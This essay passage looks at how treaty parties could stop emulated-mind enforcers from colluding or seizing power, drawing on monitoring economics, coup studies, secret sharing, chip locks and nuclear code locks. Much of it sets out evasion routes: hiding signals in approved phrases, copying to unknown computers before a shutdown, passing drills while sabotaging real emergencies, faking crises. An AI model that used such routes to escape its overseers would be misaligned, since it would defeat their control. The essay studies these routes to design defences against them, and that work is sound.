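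Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. If the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat, the first cannot tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the other lieutenant is lying. With four generals, one of them a traitor, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. Lamport and his colleagues proved that coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

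Seven clans could therefore cope with two traitors. With a threshold of five, the five loyal clans could act without the traitors' consent. Any two groups of five would share at least three clans, at least one of them loyal, so the traitors could not get two groups to approve contradictory orders.

The proof assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that each general knows who sent them, and that everyone notices if an expected message is missing. If the generals can also add signatures that traitors cannot forge, the loyal ones can agree no matter how many traitors there are, because a lieutenant can show the others the signed order he received. The public messages in Shulman's scheme would have a similar effect, since a clan could not tell two others different things if everybody read every message.

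However, the theorem guarantees only that the loyal clans will agree, and they might agree to attack a vaccine factory. The parties also cannot use it to find out how many traitors there are, and they would have to count each clan as one general, however many copies it had.

### Paying a monitor to look

A clan with the right to expose others might still not bother to watch them. Rahman (2009), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, studies how an employer can motivate a monitor whose work she cannot see. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till every night and report whether it matches the bills. If she paid him the same whatever he said, he could skip the counting and invent an answer.

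Ann therefore secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports that the till is correct. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money to find out which answer will earn his wage, and that answer is also the true one.

Treaty parties could test inspectors in the same way, by secretly asking a laboratory to hide a dummy weapon before some inspections. Let μ be the share of inspections in which they hide nothing. Rahman sets the monitor's payments at 1/μ for correctly reporting that all is well and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting a planted fault. If the parties hide a dummy in 1% of inspections, an inspector earns about 1.01 for correctly reporting a clean site and 100 for finding a dummy. An inspector who searches properly earns 2 per inspection on average. One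 who doesn't look and always reports a clean site, or always reports a weapon, averages 1, so inspectors will search if the effort costs them less than 1.

This scheme works even if the inspectors know all about it. An inspector who suspects that a dummy is in the building has more reason to search, whereas disloyal copies that suspect a loyalty test might behave well because of that suspicion. Resets would let the parties reuse a hiding place, since a fresh copy would not remember it. Public agencies already use similar methods. Rahman mentions covert tests of American airport screeners and police sending young people into bars to see whether the staff check their age.

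Under the simple scheme, an inspector who reported a real weapon would earn nothing, because her report would contradict the clean one the parties expected. She would still do better to report it as long as she thought at least 1% of the weapons inspectors find were dummies. The parties could also promise to reward real discoveries once they had confirmed them.

Rahman concludes that nobody needs to monitor the monitor. If a monitor's neglect would change the pattern of reports, payments that depend on the reports can discourage it. If neglect would never change the pattern, the reports still reveal misconduct by others as well as before, so the neglect does no harm. He also shows that a monitor who can report only yes or no is usually enough if the employer can vary the situations she faces. The short messages that Shulman wants would therefore still allow such tests.

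But Rahman assumes a disinterested mediator who gives secret instructions and enforces the payments. The principals of an enforcement body could fill this role only while they could withhold a reward. They would also need something to offer a copy who will be gone in a week, such as more posts for her clan. And the tests measure diligence, so an inspector who found every dummy weapon could still join a coup.

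### Deals between the watcher and the watched

Bob would no longer have to count the till if Ann's accomplice told him when she had taken the money. Rahman admits this is a notable weakness of his scheme. In a second example, Robinson monitors a worker, Friday, who sometimes has secret orders to shirk. The two could defeat the test by talking to each other. Rahman suggests paying Friday whenever Robinson, while on watch, reports that Friday worked, even if Friday's orders were to shirk. Friday then has a reason to lie about his orders, so Robinson cannot rely on what Friday tells him.

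The remedy would fail if the two pooled their rewards, because Friday would gain nothing by misleading his partner. Rahman proves that principals can restrain even groups that pool their information, but only if the reports could in principle reveal every disobedient plan the groups might make. An alliance of all seven clans could fabricate the reports that honest inspections would have produced, so the principals would need some evidence that did not pass through any clan.

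Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, shows how a secret deal between a supervisor and a worker can ruin supervision. In his example, a worker makes parts, some faulty, and a supervisor examines a sample and reports to the employer. If no money can change hands in secret, the employer can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie. If the worker can secretly pay the supervisor, the two will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split the money. The supervisor will then always understate the number of faults, and in Tirole's extreme case the employer would do better not to hire a supervisor.

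The payments need not be in money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found in two French public bodies that foremen usually sided with their workers and were poor sources of information about them. Long relationships make such deals easier to keep, which Tirole thinks helps to explain why organisations use outside consultants and mobile corps of civil servants. He adds that a corrupt supervisor can still be useful if the employer can observe some result of the work and tie the supervisor's pay to it. For a treaty, satellite pictures might provide such an observation.

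An inspector can also agree in advance not to inspect. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from an agreement to falsify an inspection's findings. Agreeing not to inspect would suit rival clans well, since neither would have to forge anything or know what the other was hiding.

### Secret incentives

People making a corrupt deal have to agree on a price, which is harder when one of them has private information that affects it. Laffont and Martimort (1997) used this idea to show how private information limits collusion. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) extend the idea by having the principal create the private information.

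In the simplest version of their model, a violator gains π from an offence and loses k if an inspector reports it, where k is greater than π. An inspector who accepts a bribe loses her wage w if the principal discovers the false report, which happens with probability q. She therefore accepts any bribe larger than qw. If everyone knows her wage, it must be at least π/q for the bribe to take the violator's entire profit.

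Suppose that cheating is worth 10, being reported costs 20, and the principal discovers half of all false reports. If the violator knows the inspectors' wage, it must be 20 to deter him. Now suppose that half the inspectors secretly earn 20 and the others earn nothing. If the violator offers a bribe of 10, every inspector accepts it and he makes no profit. If he offers a token bribe, the half who earn 20 report him, and he makes nothing on average, because 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. The average wage has fallen to 10, and the deterrent is as strong as before.

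Ortner and Chassang find that the cheapest spread of wages is one in which the share of inspectors who earn w or less is

(k − π) / (k − qw),

for wages between 0 and π/q. In the example, half the inspectors still earn nothing and the others earn various amounts up to 20. The average is about 6.1, which is 69 per cent less than the known wage. More generally, secret wages save over half the cost whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain from cheating.

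The saving is less certain if inspectors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes. If strong scruples are more common than weak ones within the relevant range, varying the wages can make bribery more profitable. Copies of one template would probably have similar scruples. Secret incentives would then be particularly useful, because they would restore uncertainty that copying had removed.

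Paying inspectors so unequally for the same work would be unfair, and Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how closely the principal checks them instead. An honest inspector loses nothing by being checked closely. They cite Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A principal could likewise recheck nearly all of one inspector's reports and few of another's, and tell each privately which to expect.

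Threats can silence a monitor as effectively as bribes. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) considers a wrongdoer who cannot see what a monitor reports but can see whether the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes only after an accusation, the wrongdoer can threaten the monitor with severe retaliation for any intervention. The monitor then keeps quiet, the principal does not intervene, and the wrongdoer never has to carry out the threat.

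The principal can make the threat harder to sustain by sometimes intervening when nobody has complained. If principals investigated 20 per cent of the clans that nobody had accused, a clan that relied on threats would have to punish a silent colleague one time in five or stop being believed. Chassang and Padró i Miquel add that it may be best to ignore some accusations as well, so that an investigation reveals even less about who complained. They also allow for malicious monitors, who benefit when the principal intervenes against an honest person, as rival clans often would.

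### Clans that can read each other's minds

Ortner and Chassang assume that inspectors cannot prove to a violator what their incentives are. A human inspector may claim to be under close scrutiny, but one who isn't can make the same claim to get a larger bribe. An emulated inspector could let the violator examine her memory. If rival clans had the tools to examine memories, they could learn the smallest bribe each inspector would accept and offer exactly that much.

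The principals could not solve the problem by keeping the inspector ignorant of her own incentives. In the example, an inspector who knew only that she had an even chance of earning 20 or nothing would weigh a bribe against the average of 10 and accept anything over 5. The violator would keep half his profit. Secret incentives work only if the inspector knows them, so anyone who can read her mind can discover them.

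Rahman's scheme is less exposed to mind reading. Bob doesn't know whether Ann has taken the money until he counts it, so reading his mind before then would reveal nothing. The people who staged the violation know the secret, so principals should have their own people hide the dummy weapons, rather than copies whose minds another clan might be able to read.

Running a copy of a rival's template would reveal less than reading the mind of an inspector on duty, because the template predates her secret instructions. But a clan could use the template to rehearse a conspiracy, trying a different offer on each of a thousand copies and then making the one that worked best. The principals would need to prevent the clans from obtaining each other's templates, even though each party would want to examine its rivals' templates before admitting them to the force.

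Mind reading would also make promises between clans more credible. A clan that proposed a joint seizure of power could open its mind to show that it intended to share the results fairly. Fear of betrayal helps deter human conspirators, but clans that could verify one another's intentions would have much less of this fear. The principals' examiners should therefore be able to read any enforcer's mind, but the host program should prevent enforcers from reading each other's.

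### What happened when rulers split their armies

Many rulers have set up rival armed forces so that one could resist another, a practice that political scientists call counterbalancing. In a 1999 study, James Quinlivan examined how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from coups. They gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built second armies alongside the regular ones, and ran several security agencies that spied on one another.

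Syria shows both the danger and the value of the practice. In 1984, after President Hafez al-Assad had been seriously ill, his brother Rifaat moved troops into Damascus from the Defence Companies, a force meant to protect the government. Other units stayed loyal and blocked them, and Rifaat eventually went abroad. If the government had relied on a single guard force, that force might have taken power. But Quinlivan's three cases were all governments that had survived, so they cannot show how often the same methods fail.

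In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) used 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterbalanced their armies. But these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) was also unimpressed by how well counterbalancing prevents coups and wanted the results tested with other measures of counterbalancing.

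The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of the book that grew out of De Bruin's article, reports that 12 of the 16 coup attempts in the case studies failed. The case studies suggest that rival forces seldom stopped a coup by making it harder to organise. More often, members of the rival force resisted because they expected the new rulers to demote or disband them. A clan would have the same reason to resist if another clan's coup would remove it from its posts. It would have much less reason if the plotters could convince it that it would keep them, which is another argument against letting clans read each other's minds.

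The kind of force also seems to matter. New popular militias and intelligence services were followed by a higher risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police forces had no statistically significant effect. This is discouraging for an inspectorate, because much of its work resembles that of an intelligence service. However, according to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin could not rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup, in which case the threat they expected would explain both the new force and the attempt.

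If a new rival does provoke the existing force, the parties would be safer appointing all their clans before any of them held weapons. A clan that already ran the enforcement body alone would see six new clans as a threat to its position. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, a 2025 article on how dictators split their forces, also builds on research that finds that such measures need the right timing to succeed.

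Armed rivals raise the risk that a failed coup will become a civil war. About a quarter of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup, according to De Bruin's *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (2016). She argues that escalation is most likely when several independent forces are stationed near the centre of power. Most coup attempts do not lead to civil war, and just under half involve any deaths, as she reports in *Will there be blood?* (2019). The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but a coup there in 1965 grew into a civil war.

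These findings concern human soldiers, but they suggest that a rival clan is more useful for defeating a coup than for deterring one. A fight between clans would also do more damage if they controlled the weapons they had taken from everyone else.

### Shulman's safeguards against colluding enforcers

Shulman's safeguards against cheating by one party work less evenly against enforcers from different lineages who want to cheat all the parties together.

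Joint teams would be hard to corrupt at first, but Shulman's proposal limits only the messages that leave a team, so members could talk to each other freely. They would share the same work and danger, and might become closer to one another than to governments they had never met. The parties could reduce this risk by reshuffling teams often and at random.

The open-source program would not stop copies that had chosen to conspire. Its protection from tampering might even help them, unless it allowed the parties' examiners to look inside. Fast-running copies would also have plenty of time to search the published code for weaknesses.

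A united team could agree to ignore what it saw in its shared sensory feeds. The feeds are more useful against collusion when principals use them to test the whole team at once. If the principals staged a violation in full view and no member reported it, they would know that every member was negligent or corrupt.

Independent alarms offer the best protection against collusion, because one loyal member is enough to reveal a plot. They would also produce false alarms. If 1,000 teams had seven members each, and each member raised a false alarm once in 10,000 days, the principals would receive about five a week. The principals would have to investigate every alarm quickly, since plotters might begin by raising false ones to tire them out. A public alarm would also identify the accuser to her colleagues. The parties could add a private channel and hide its use by investigating some teams at random.

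Short public messages would make it hard for a corrupt team to recruit others, though enforcers could hide information in their choice of words. If each message were one of 16 approved phrases, ten messages could identify a patch of ground about 20 metres across anywhere on Earth. Clans that had planned a plot in advance could start it with a single prearranged phrase. Sending every message at a fixed time would stop enforcers from also signalling through timing. But the limit on length could prevent a loyal member who reports a conspiracy from sending the evidence for it.

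Regular resets would break up the long relationships that help people keep corrupt promises. A copy could not collect next month on a favour she did today, and her partner would not remember owing it. Resets would not affect a deal two templates made before operators saved them. Resets would also erase honest suspicions. An inspector who noticed something odd about a colleague three times would forget all three, so the parties should have her record what she notices where her successor can read it and no other clan can alter it.

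All these safeguards require at least one member of each team to stay loyal. If every member joined the plot, only evidence from outside the team would reveal it, and the best source would be violations that the principals had staged themselves.

### How rivalry breaks down

Rival clans might divide the world between them, as firms in a cartel divide a market. One clan could ignore whatever another did in Asia in return for the same treatment in Europe. Both would keep filing reports, and neither would have to disobey an order openly. The governments might notice only when they tried to change something and a clan refused to give up its territory.

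The parties could make such a deal hard to keep by assigning clans to inspections by lot. A clan could not promise to ignore violations at a site if it did not know whether it would be sent there. Staged violations would also help, especially if the parties compared how often each clan exposed each of the others. If a clan found every dummy weapon except those held by one rival, the parties would have reason to suspect a deal between the two.

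A fight between clans could begin without any of them wanting one. A clan that believed another was preparing to seize power would be tempted to strike first, and the other, knowing this, might decide not to wait either. Copies running at 1,000 times human speed could do an hour of such reasoning in 3.6 seconds, too fast for any government to intervene. The principals could require a delay before any weapon fired, and keep every weapon locked until several clans released it. These measures would slow the response to a real violator but remove most of the advantage of striking first.

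Clans might instead cover for each other because each had something to hide. Suppose that mutual silence is worth v to a clan every month, and that the arrangement has a probability δ of surviving from one month to the next. If the clan reports its partner, it earns a reward R and the arrangement ends. Silence pays better if

δv / (1 − δ) > R.

If v is 1 and δ is 0.9, the principals must offer a reward of more than 9 to break the silence. If random reassignment reduces δ to 0.5, a reward of more than 1 is enough.

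Clans that stay silent about each other's offences may appear to behave perfectly. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention a study of eBay in which 99.1 per cent of the feedback was positive, which they attribute to fear of retaliation. A fall in accusations would not show that the clans were behaving better either, because Ortner and Chassang prove that a change of incentives can move reports of crime and actual crime in opposite directions. Principals could learn more by secretly assigning inspectors to different levels of scrutiny and comparing their reports. If those under close scrutiny reported far more offences, the others were probably accepting bribes.

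Rewards for exposing a rival could also encourage false accusations. A clan that stood to inherit its rival's posts might plant evidence against it. The parties could reward the accuser modestly and give the vacant posts to copies of a reserve template, so that no serving clan gained power from another's removal. They should reward only accusations that independent evidence confirmed, and punish clans that made false ones up.

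The clans would also need to remain attached to different patrons, ideally ones that distrust each other but still want the treaty to last. If one treaty party came to control the others, all seven clans would answer to the same government and would have less reason to expose one another, even though no template had changed. Close friendship between the parties might have a similar effect over many years. Extreme hostility would be no better, because each party might rather see the treaty fail than let a rival's clan succeed.

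## Who controls the resets, the hardware and the off switch

At each reset, an operator has to end one copy and start the next. A committee has to approve each new template, analysts have to read what the rival clans report about one another, and somebody has to supply the computers and electricity. The treaty could bar enforcers from all these posts, but the people who filled them could then take over the enforcement body themselves.

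The official in charge of resets could build up a private force by letting copies that liked her run past their terms and resetting any copy that reported her. A committee could approve only templates who admired its members. If an analyst hid a few reports, the treaty parties might never learn that one clan had accused another.

In political theory, the sovereign is whoever has the final say. In an emulated enforcement body, that would be whoever gave the orders about resets, templates and hardware and was obeyed. A minister who signed the reset order every week would not control the resets if the operators took their instructions from the enforcers. To prevent capture, the treaty parties would have to control resets, templates and hardware in practice. They would also have to divide that control among themselves, or one party could use it to rule the others.

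### Keys that several parties must use together

The parties could encrypt the template and split the key so that no government holds all of it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this, called secret sharing. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line. If the key is 7, a dealer can choose a line with height 7 at 0 and a random slope, say 5, and give three holders its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two holders can trace the line back to 0 and find the key.

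To require five holders out of seven, the dealer uses a curve with four random coefficients,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴,

where s is the key, and gives party i the value f(i). Five parties have five equations for five unknowns, so they can solve for s. The dealer does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. Four parties then learn nothing at all, because every possible key still fits their shares.

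With seven parties, 21 different groups of five could unlock the template. The parties could lose two shares and still unlock it, but any three of them could block a decision permanently by refusing to cooperate. The parties would also need time to respond. If each government had an independent 70 per cent chance of answering within an hour, at least five would do so about 65 per cent of the time, and all seven only 8 per cent.

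If the parties took three hours to collect five approvals for an emergency reset, enforcers running at 1,000 times human speed would have 125 subjective days to prepare. The parties could avoid this by having a timer reset every copy automatically and requiring five approvals to skip a reset or extend a term. If the parties were then slow to act or deadlocked, the resets would still happen and the enforcers' terms would end on schedule.

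Another weakness of secret sharing is that a computer has to combine the shares. That computer briefly holds the whole key, and enforcers who maintained it could copy the key. It is safer for each party to sign an order separately and for the lock to count the signatures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions signature schemes of this kind as a way to make several parties authorise the training of an advanced AI model.

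Signatures prove who approved an order but not whether the signers understood it. Enforcers could invent a crisis and persuade five honest governments to extend the enforcers' terms, so the parties would need some information from other sources. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to detect Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Treaty parties that closed their own intelligence services because the enforcers did the job better would lose this check.

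The parties also have to keep the template safe. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests storing copies of a constitution-enforcing AI in several places, so that nobody can destroy them all, and reloading the original to check later versions. Storing a human template in several places would give thieves more places to steal it from. If the template were encrypted, a thief would still need five shares of the key, but someone who stole a running copy would not need the key.

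### Machines on several parties' territory

A government that hosted all the enforcers' computers could stop them by cutting off the electricity. If the parties spread the machines over seven countries, and the force needed only four of the sites to operate, it would take any four hosts acting together to shut it down. Each host could check its own electricity meter to see whether its machines were off, whatever the enforcers said.

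Enforcers who expected a shutdown, however, could send themselves to computers the parties did not know about before the power went off, and those running fast might need only a minute's warning. To prevent this, the hosts would have to cut the network connections at the same time as the electricity, and the parties would need to know where all the powerful computers in the world were.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival states could come to trust locked AI chips. Each chip would have a second processor, in a tamper-resistant casing, that checks whether the chip follows agreed rules. Similar locks could stop the enforcers' computers from running any copy past its term.

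A rival might suspect a hidden flaw in such a lock. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could put two checking processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and have the device lock itself if the processors' outputs differ. The blocs could also put one protective casing inside another. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as the blocs did not collude.

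This arrangement would make it hard for enforcers to corrupt the lock through one manufacturer. But it would also let each bloc stop enforcement, since a bloc could secretly build its processor to give a wrong answer on a chosen day. Aarne and Petrie similarly warn against letting one bloc alone make the checking processor for the other's chips, because a flaw in the part that handles operating licences might let the maker restrict those chips unexpectedly.

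Aarne and Petrie also describe how to supervise the factories. Representatives of each bloc would be on site, randomly chosen laboratories would test the processors, and inspectors would examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. If inspectors sampled one device in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one doctored device if 1,000 had been doctored, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if just one had. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful AI model. It might also be enough to run one copy of an enforcer that nobody ever reset.

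The people or programs that make, repair and test the locks matter as much as the people who hold the keys. The parties might be tempted to give this work to copies because copies would be fast, cheap and already vetted, but that would mean relying on the enforcers to maintain their own restraints.

### Reserves and mandates that lapse

The principals' own reserve force can make a takeover not worth attempting, as in the worked example of the guard, but only if it does not depend on the enforcers. A reserve that used the enforcers' maps, communications or computing would fail when the principals needed it. Human soldiers could not react fast enough to fight software that plans a thousand times faster than them. But they could guard power stations, network cables and chip factories, where they would only have to hold their positions and, if ordered, switch off the equipment there.

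A ruler who cannot lock a weapon may have to destroy it to keep it from his own army. France exploded a nuclear device in Algeria in April 1961 during a revolt by its generals, reportedly to keep them from seizing it. Principals with a reserve could similarly threaten to destroy the enforcers' hardware, but the threat would be less credible if the same computers ran hospitals and banks.

The parties could instead give the enforcement body a budget and a mandate that end on a fixed date. The US Constitution similarly forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Enforcers who wanted to stay in power would then have to win a vote to renew their mandate, rather than only having to prevent a vote to end a permanent one.

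Arms control treaties already have end dates. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), between the United States and the Soviet Union, was to last 15 years. The United States and Russia renewed its eventual successor, New START, for five years shortly before it was due to expire. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes this history and adds that Russia later suspended its participation before the new end date, accusing the United States of violations. So a treaty may not last until its end date.

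When an ordinary treaty expires, governments stop being bound by it. An armed enforcement body would also have to hand over its weapons, and enforcers bent on capture would refuse. Cutting off their funding would not help if they could earn money or seize what they needed. The expiry would therefore have to be built into the hardware they run on. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes operating licences among the mechanisms AI chips could have. If a chip stopped working when its licence ran out, the expiry would not depend on the enforcers' consent.

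An enforcer at 1,000 times human speed would experience 82 years during a 30-day licence, which is ample time to look for a way round it. An hourly licence would reduce this to about six weeks, but then a brief network failure or a party that jammed the signal could disarm the whole force.

In its essay on AI guards for every star system, Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the settled galaxies had drifted too far apart to harm one another. A treaty body might likewise disband when the parties no longer needed it. But if the enforcers decided when that time had come, they could put off disbanding indefinitely. A fixed end date would be harder for them to dispute. Forethought also warns that rules that are hard to update may lock in a bad policy, while people with bad intentions may alter rules that are easy to update. An expiring mandate deals with lock-in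 by forcing the parties to reconsider, but it does little to stop people with bad intentions from changing the rules.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Hurwicz thought that physical devices that need no guard were probably a minor part of the answer to Juvenal's question, "Who will guard the guards?" The most important real device of this kind is the permissive action link, a coded lock built into many American nuclear weapons. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, it prevents anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code.

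The United States adopted these locks because foreign soldiers had custody of its weapons. In about 1960, American officials inspecting NATO bases found fully armed bombs on foreign aircraft, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, a young American sentry with a carbine was the only sign of American control. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. A declassified review in the National Security Archive shows that officials were considering whether to fit them to all weapons stationed abroad, or only to critical ones with long range, high yield and a quick reaction time.

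The early locks took a four-digit code. Someone trying one code a second could get through all 10,000 in less than three hours, so designers later made the locks disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. In more advanced models, an attempt to bypass the lock also makes the weapon unusable until a factory rebuilds it. Most technical details remain secret, so outsiders cannot check how well these protections work.

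A similar lock on America's Minuteman missiles blocked the launch command. Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer, says that until 1977 its code was eight zeros. The crews knew the code, and their checklist told them to check that the panel was set to it. The Pentagon told Congress nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

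Blair replied by quoting the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual instructed crews to keep the switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". According to the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, the command set out in 1977 to remove the code from the launch centres so that they could no longer launch independently. From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order. The manual alone does not establish what the switches showed during a launch, though Blair says that he and thousands of other crew members could confirm it. More importantly, the history leaves little doubt that the people the lock was meant to restrain had the code.

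Strategic Air Command made the change to save money. It wanted to employ fewer crews, so each crew would be on duty more often. To give them some relief, it planned to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, and it needed the lock to replace the watch that officer would have kept. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules. A treaty enforcement body could decay in a similar way if a tired technician left the reset system in test mode, or if somebody stored all seven shares of a key in one safe for convenience.

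Speed alone would not help enforcers open a well-made lock. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying every 12-digit code would take about 32 years, and a modern cryptographic key is far longer. Enforcers would have a better chance of getting past the lock by deceiving the people who hold the code. If they also ran the warning system, they could falsely report an attack and ask for the weapons to be released.

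### Open and decentralised monitoring

Some writers want to avoid having a central office that anyone could seize. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann consider how to monitor weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, which could be small enough to build in an ordinary laboratory. They argue that the public would trust an automated system to enforce arms control only if its design were open and its control decentralised.

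Peterson and colleagues compare three kinds of monitoring. A central authority could watch everybody, which tends to lead to abuse. Citizens could watch the authority in return, which would limit abuse but destroy privacy. They prefer a third option, a network of automatic monitors that reveal nothing to any human unless they detect something on an agreed list. Shulman's joint teams resemble this network in that they may send only short messages, but his monitors are people who could decide to break the rules.

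Peterson and colleagues cite an early American example, ThinThread, a surveillance programme started by William Binney, a senior NSA official. It kept information about individuals encrypted unless a judge found good reason to suspect a serious crime. The NSA cancelled it just before the attacks of September 2001, and its eventual replacement lacked these protections. An agency that can replace the monitoring system it runs can therefore drop the safeguards whenever it wants.

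To prevent this, Peterson and colleagues propose "a mutually-watching system of watchers", which would have a monopoly on force and act immediately against any watcher that malfunctioned. All the parties would release it at the same time, so nobody would have to trust a single institution. Peterson and colleagues admit that one party might be ready before the others and strike first, and they see no simple solution.

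The case against a central office is convincing, because whoever captured it would control everything. But without one, the watchers would decide among themselves which of them had malfunctioned. If most came to regard loyalty to the treaty parties as a malfunction, they could remove the loyal minority. The parties would still need a way to overrule the whole network.

Their discussion of cryptocurrency shows what such an override could look like. In 2016 hackers exploited a bug in the DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum network, and took about $60 million in Ethereum's currency. Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the software that reversed the theft. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent, because the rules in the code were supposed to be final. Treaty parties might welcome a similar power if enforcers discovered a bug in the locks meant to restrain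 them. But the reversal worked because people who wanted it ran enough of the network's computers, and enforcers who ran all the computers could ignore the new version.

Peterson and colleagues rightly point out that if software is provably secure, even a cleverer attacker cannot break in. This is the best available defence against enforcers who think faster than their principals. They concede that the proofs assume the hardware is trustworthy, when it may contain a secret trap door. A processor with a randomly chosen layout would be harder to corrupt, but they estimate that it would perform at least ten times worse for its cost. They add that software developers rarely accept even a 3 per cent penalty for security. Governments might accept a larger one when deciding who controls the world's weapons.

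### When the switch helps a cheat

An off switch that the parties can use easily would also help a party that planned to cheat. That party could turn off the enforcers an hour before moving a hidden weapon and claim to have seen signs of a rebellion. If any one party could use the switch alone, the treaty would protect the others only while every party was honest, when they would hardly need enforcement.

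*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* describes a milder version of this problem. States with a veto in the United Nations Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from penalties for breaking nuclear rules. A state can also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limited consequences, as North Korea did in 2003.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff raised a related objection to locks on nuclear weapons. They argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, since a lock that stops an unauthorised launch may also stop an authorised one if the code fails to arrive. An article in War on the Rocks likewise argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons. The problem is harder for an enforcement body, because some of the people holding the codes might want it to fail.

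Much depends on whether enforcement stops or continues when the parties disagree. If it stops unless five of the seven governments vote to renew it, any three can end it by refusing. If it continues unless five vote to end it, enforcers would need the help of only three to stay in power. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one danger and increases the other, much as it does when clans vote on the use of force.

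A compromise would make small, reversible interventions easy and permanent ones difficult. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, applies part of this idea. Its technical body can change the rules quickly, but the changes lapse after a limited time unless an executive council approves them. Any council member can veto a change, which protects members from the technical body but would also let a member block a change aimed at its own cheating.

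Seven treaty parties with an armed enforcement body might divide control as follows.

| Order | Parties that must agree | Effect | What a cheat could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | Weapons stay locked and copies run at human speed for one day, while sensors and alarms keep working | One day without forcible enforcement |
| Early reset | 3 | Fresh copies replace all serving ones | The loss of what inspectors had learned but not recorded |
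| Longer terms | 5 | Some copies skip a scheduled reset | More time to win over a serving inspector |
| New template or end of mandate | 5 | Other enforcers take over, or the body disbands | A force that favours it, or none |

The brake would remove the enforcers' speed advantage while the parties examined the evidence. To block it, disloyal enforcers would have to silence or win over six of the seven parties. If each party could join in only one brake a year, four cheating parties could stop forcible enforcement for at most two days. That delay would be tolerable if the fastest way to build a banned weapon took ten days, but disastrous if it took one day.

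The treaty could also discourage misuse of the brake by requiring any party that used it to admit inspectors from the other parties at once. A government hiding a weapon would then attract attention by using the brake. Honest governments might also hesitate to use it, especially if they had other secrets to protect.

Mandates could expire one clan at a time. If each of the seven clans served for seven years and one mandate expired every year, parties that blocked every renewal would remove one clan a year. With five clans required to authorise force, the body could lose two and keep working, so blocking renewals would take three years to disable it, giving the other parties time to rearm or negotiate. Expiry would also be slow to remove disloyal enforcers, so the parties would still need the brake and the early reset for emergencies.

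The parties would also have to use the off switch regularly to know that it worked. A drill would test the machinery, so a disloyal copy could not pass it by behaving well. But enforcers who serviced the switch could let it work in every drill and fail in a real emergency, if they could tell the two apart. The parties should therefore hold drills without warning, using the same signatures and switches as in an emergency, and employ people outside the enforcement body to repair whatever failed.
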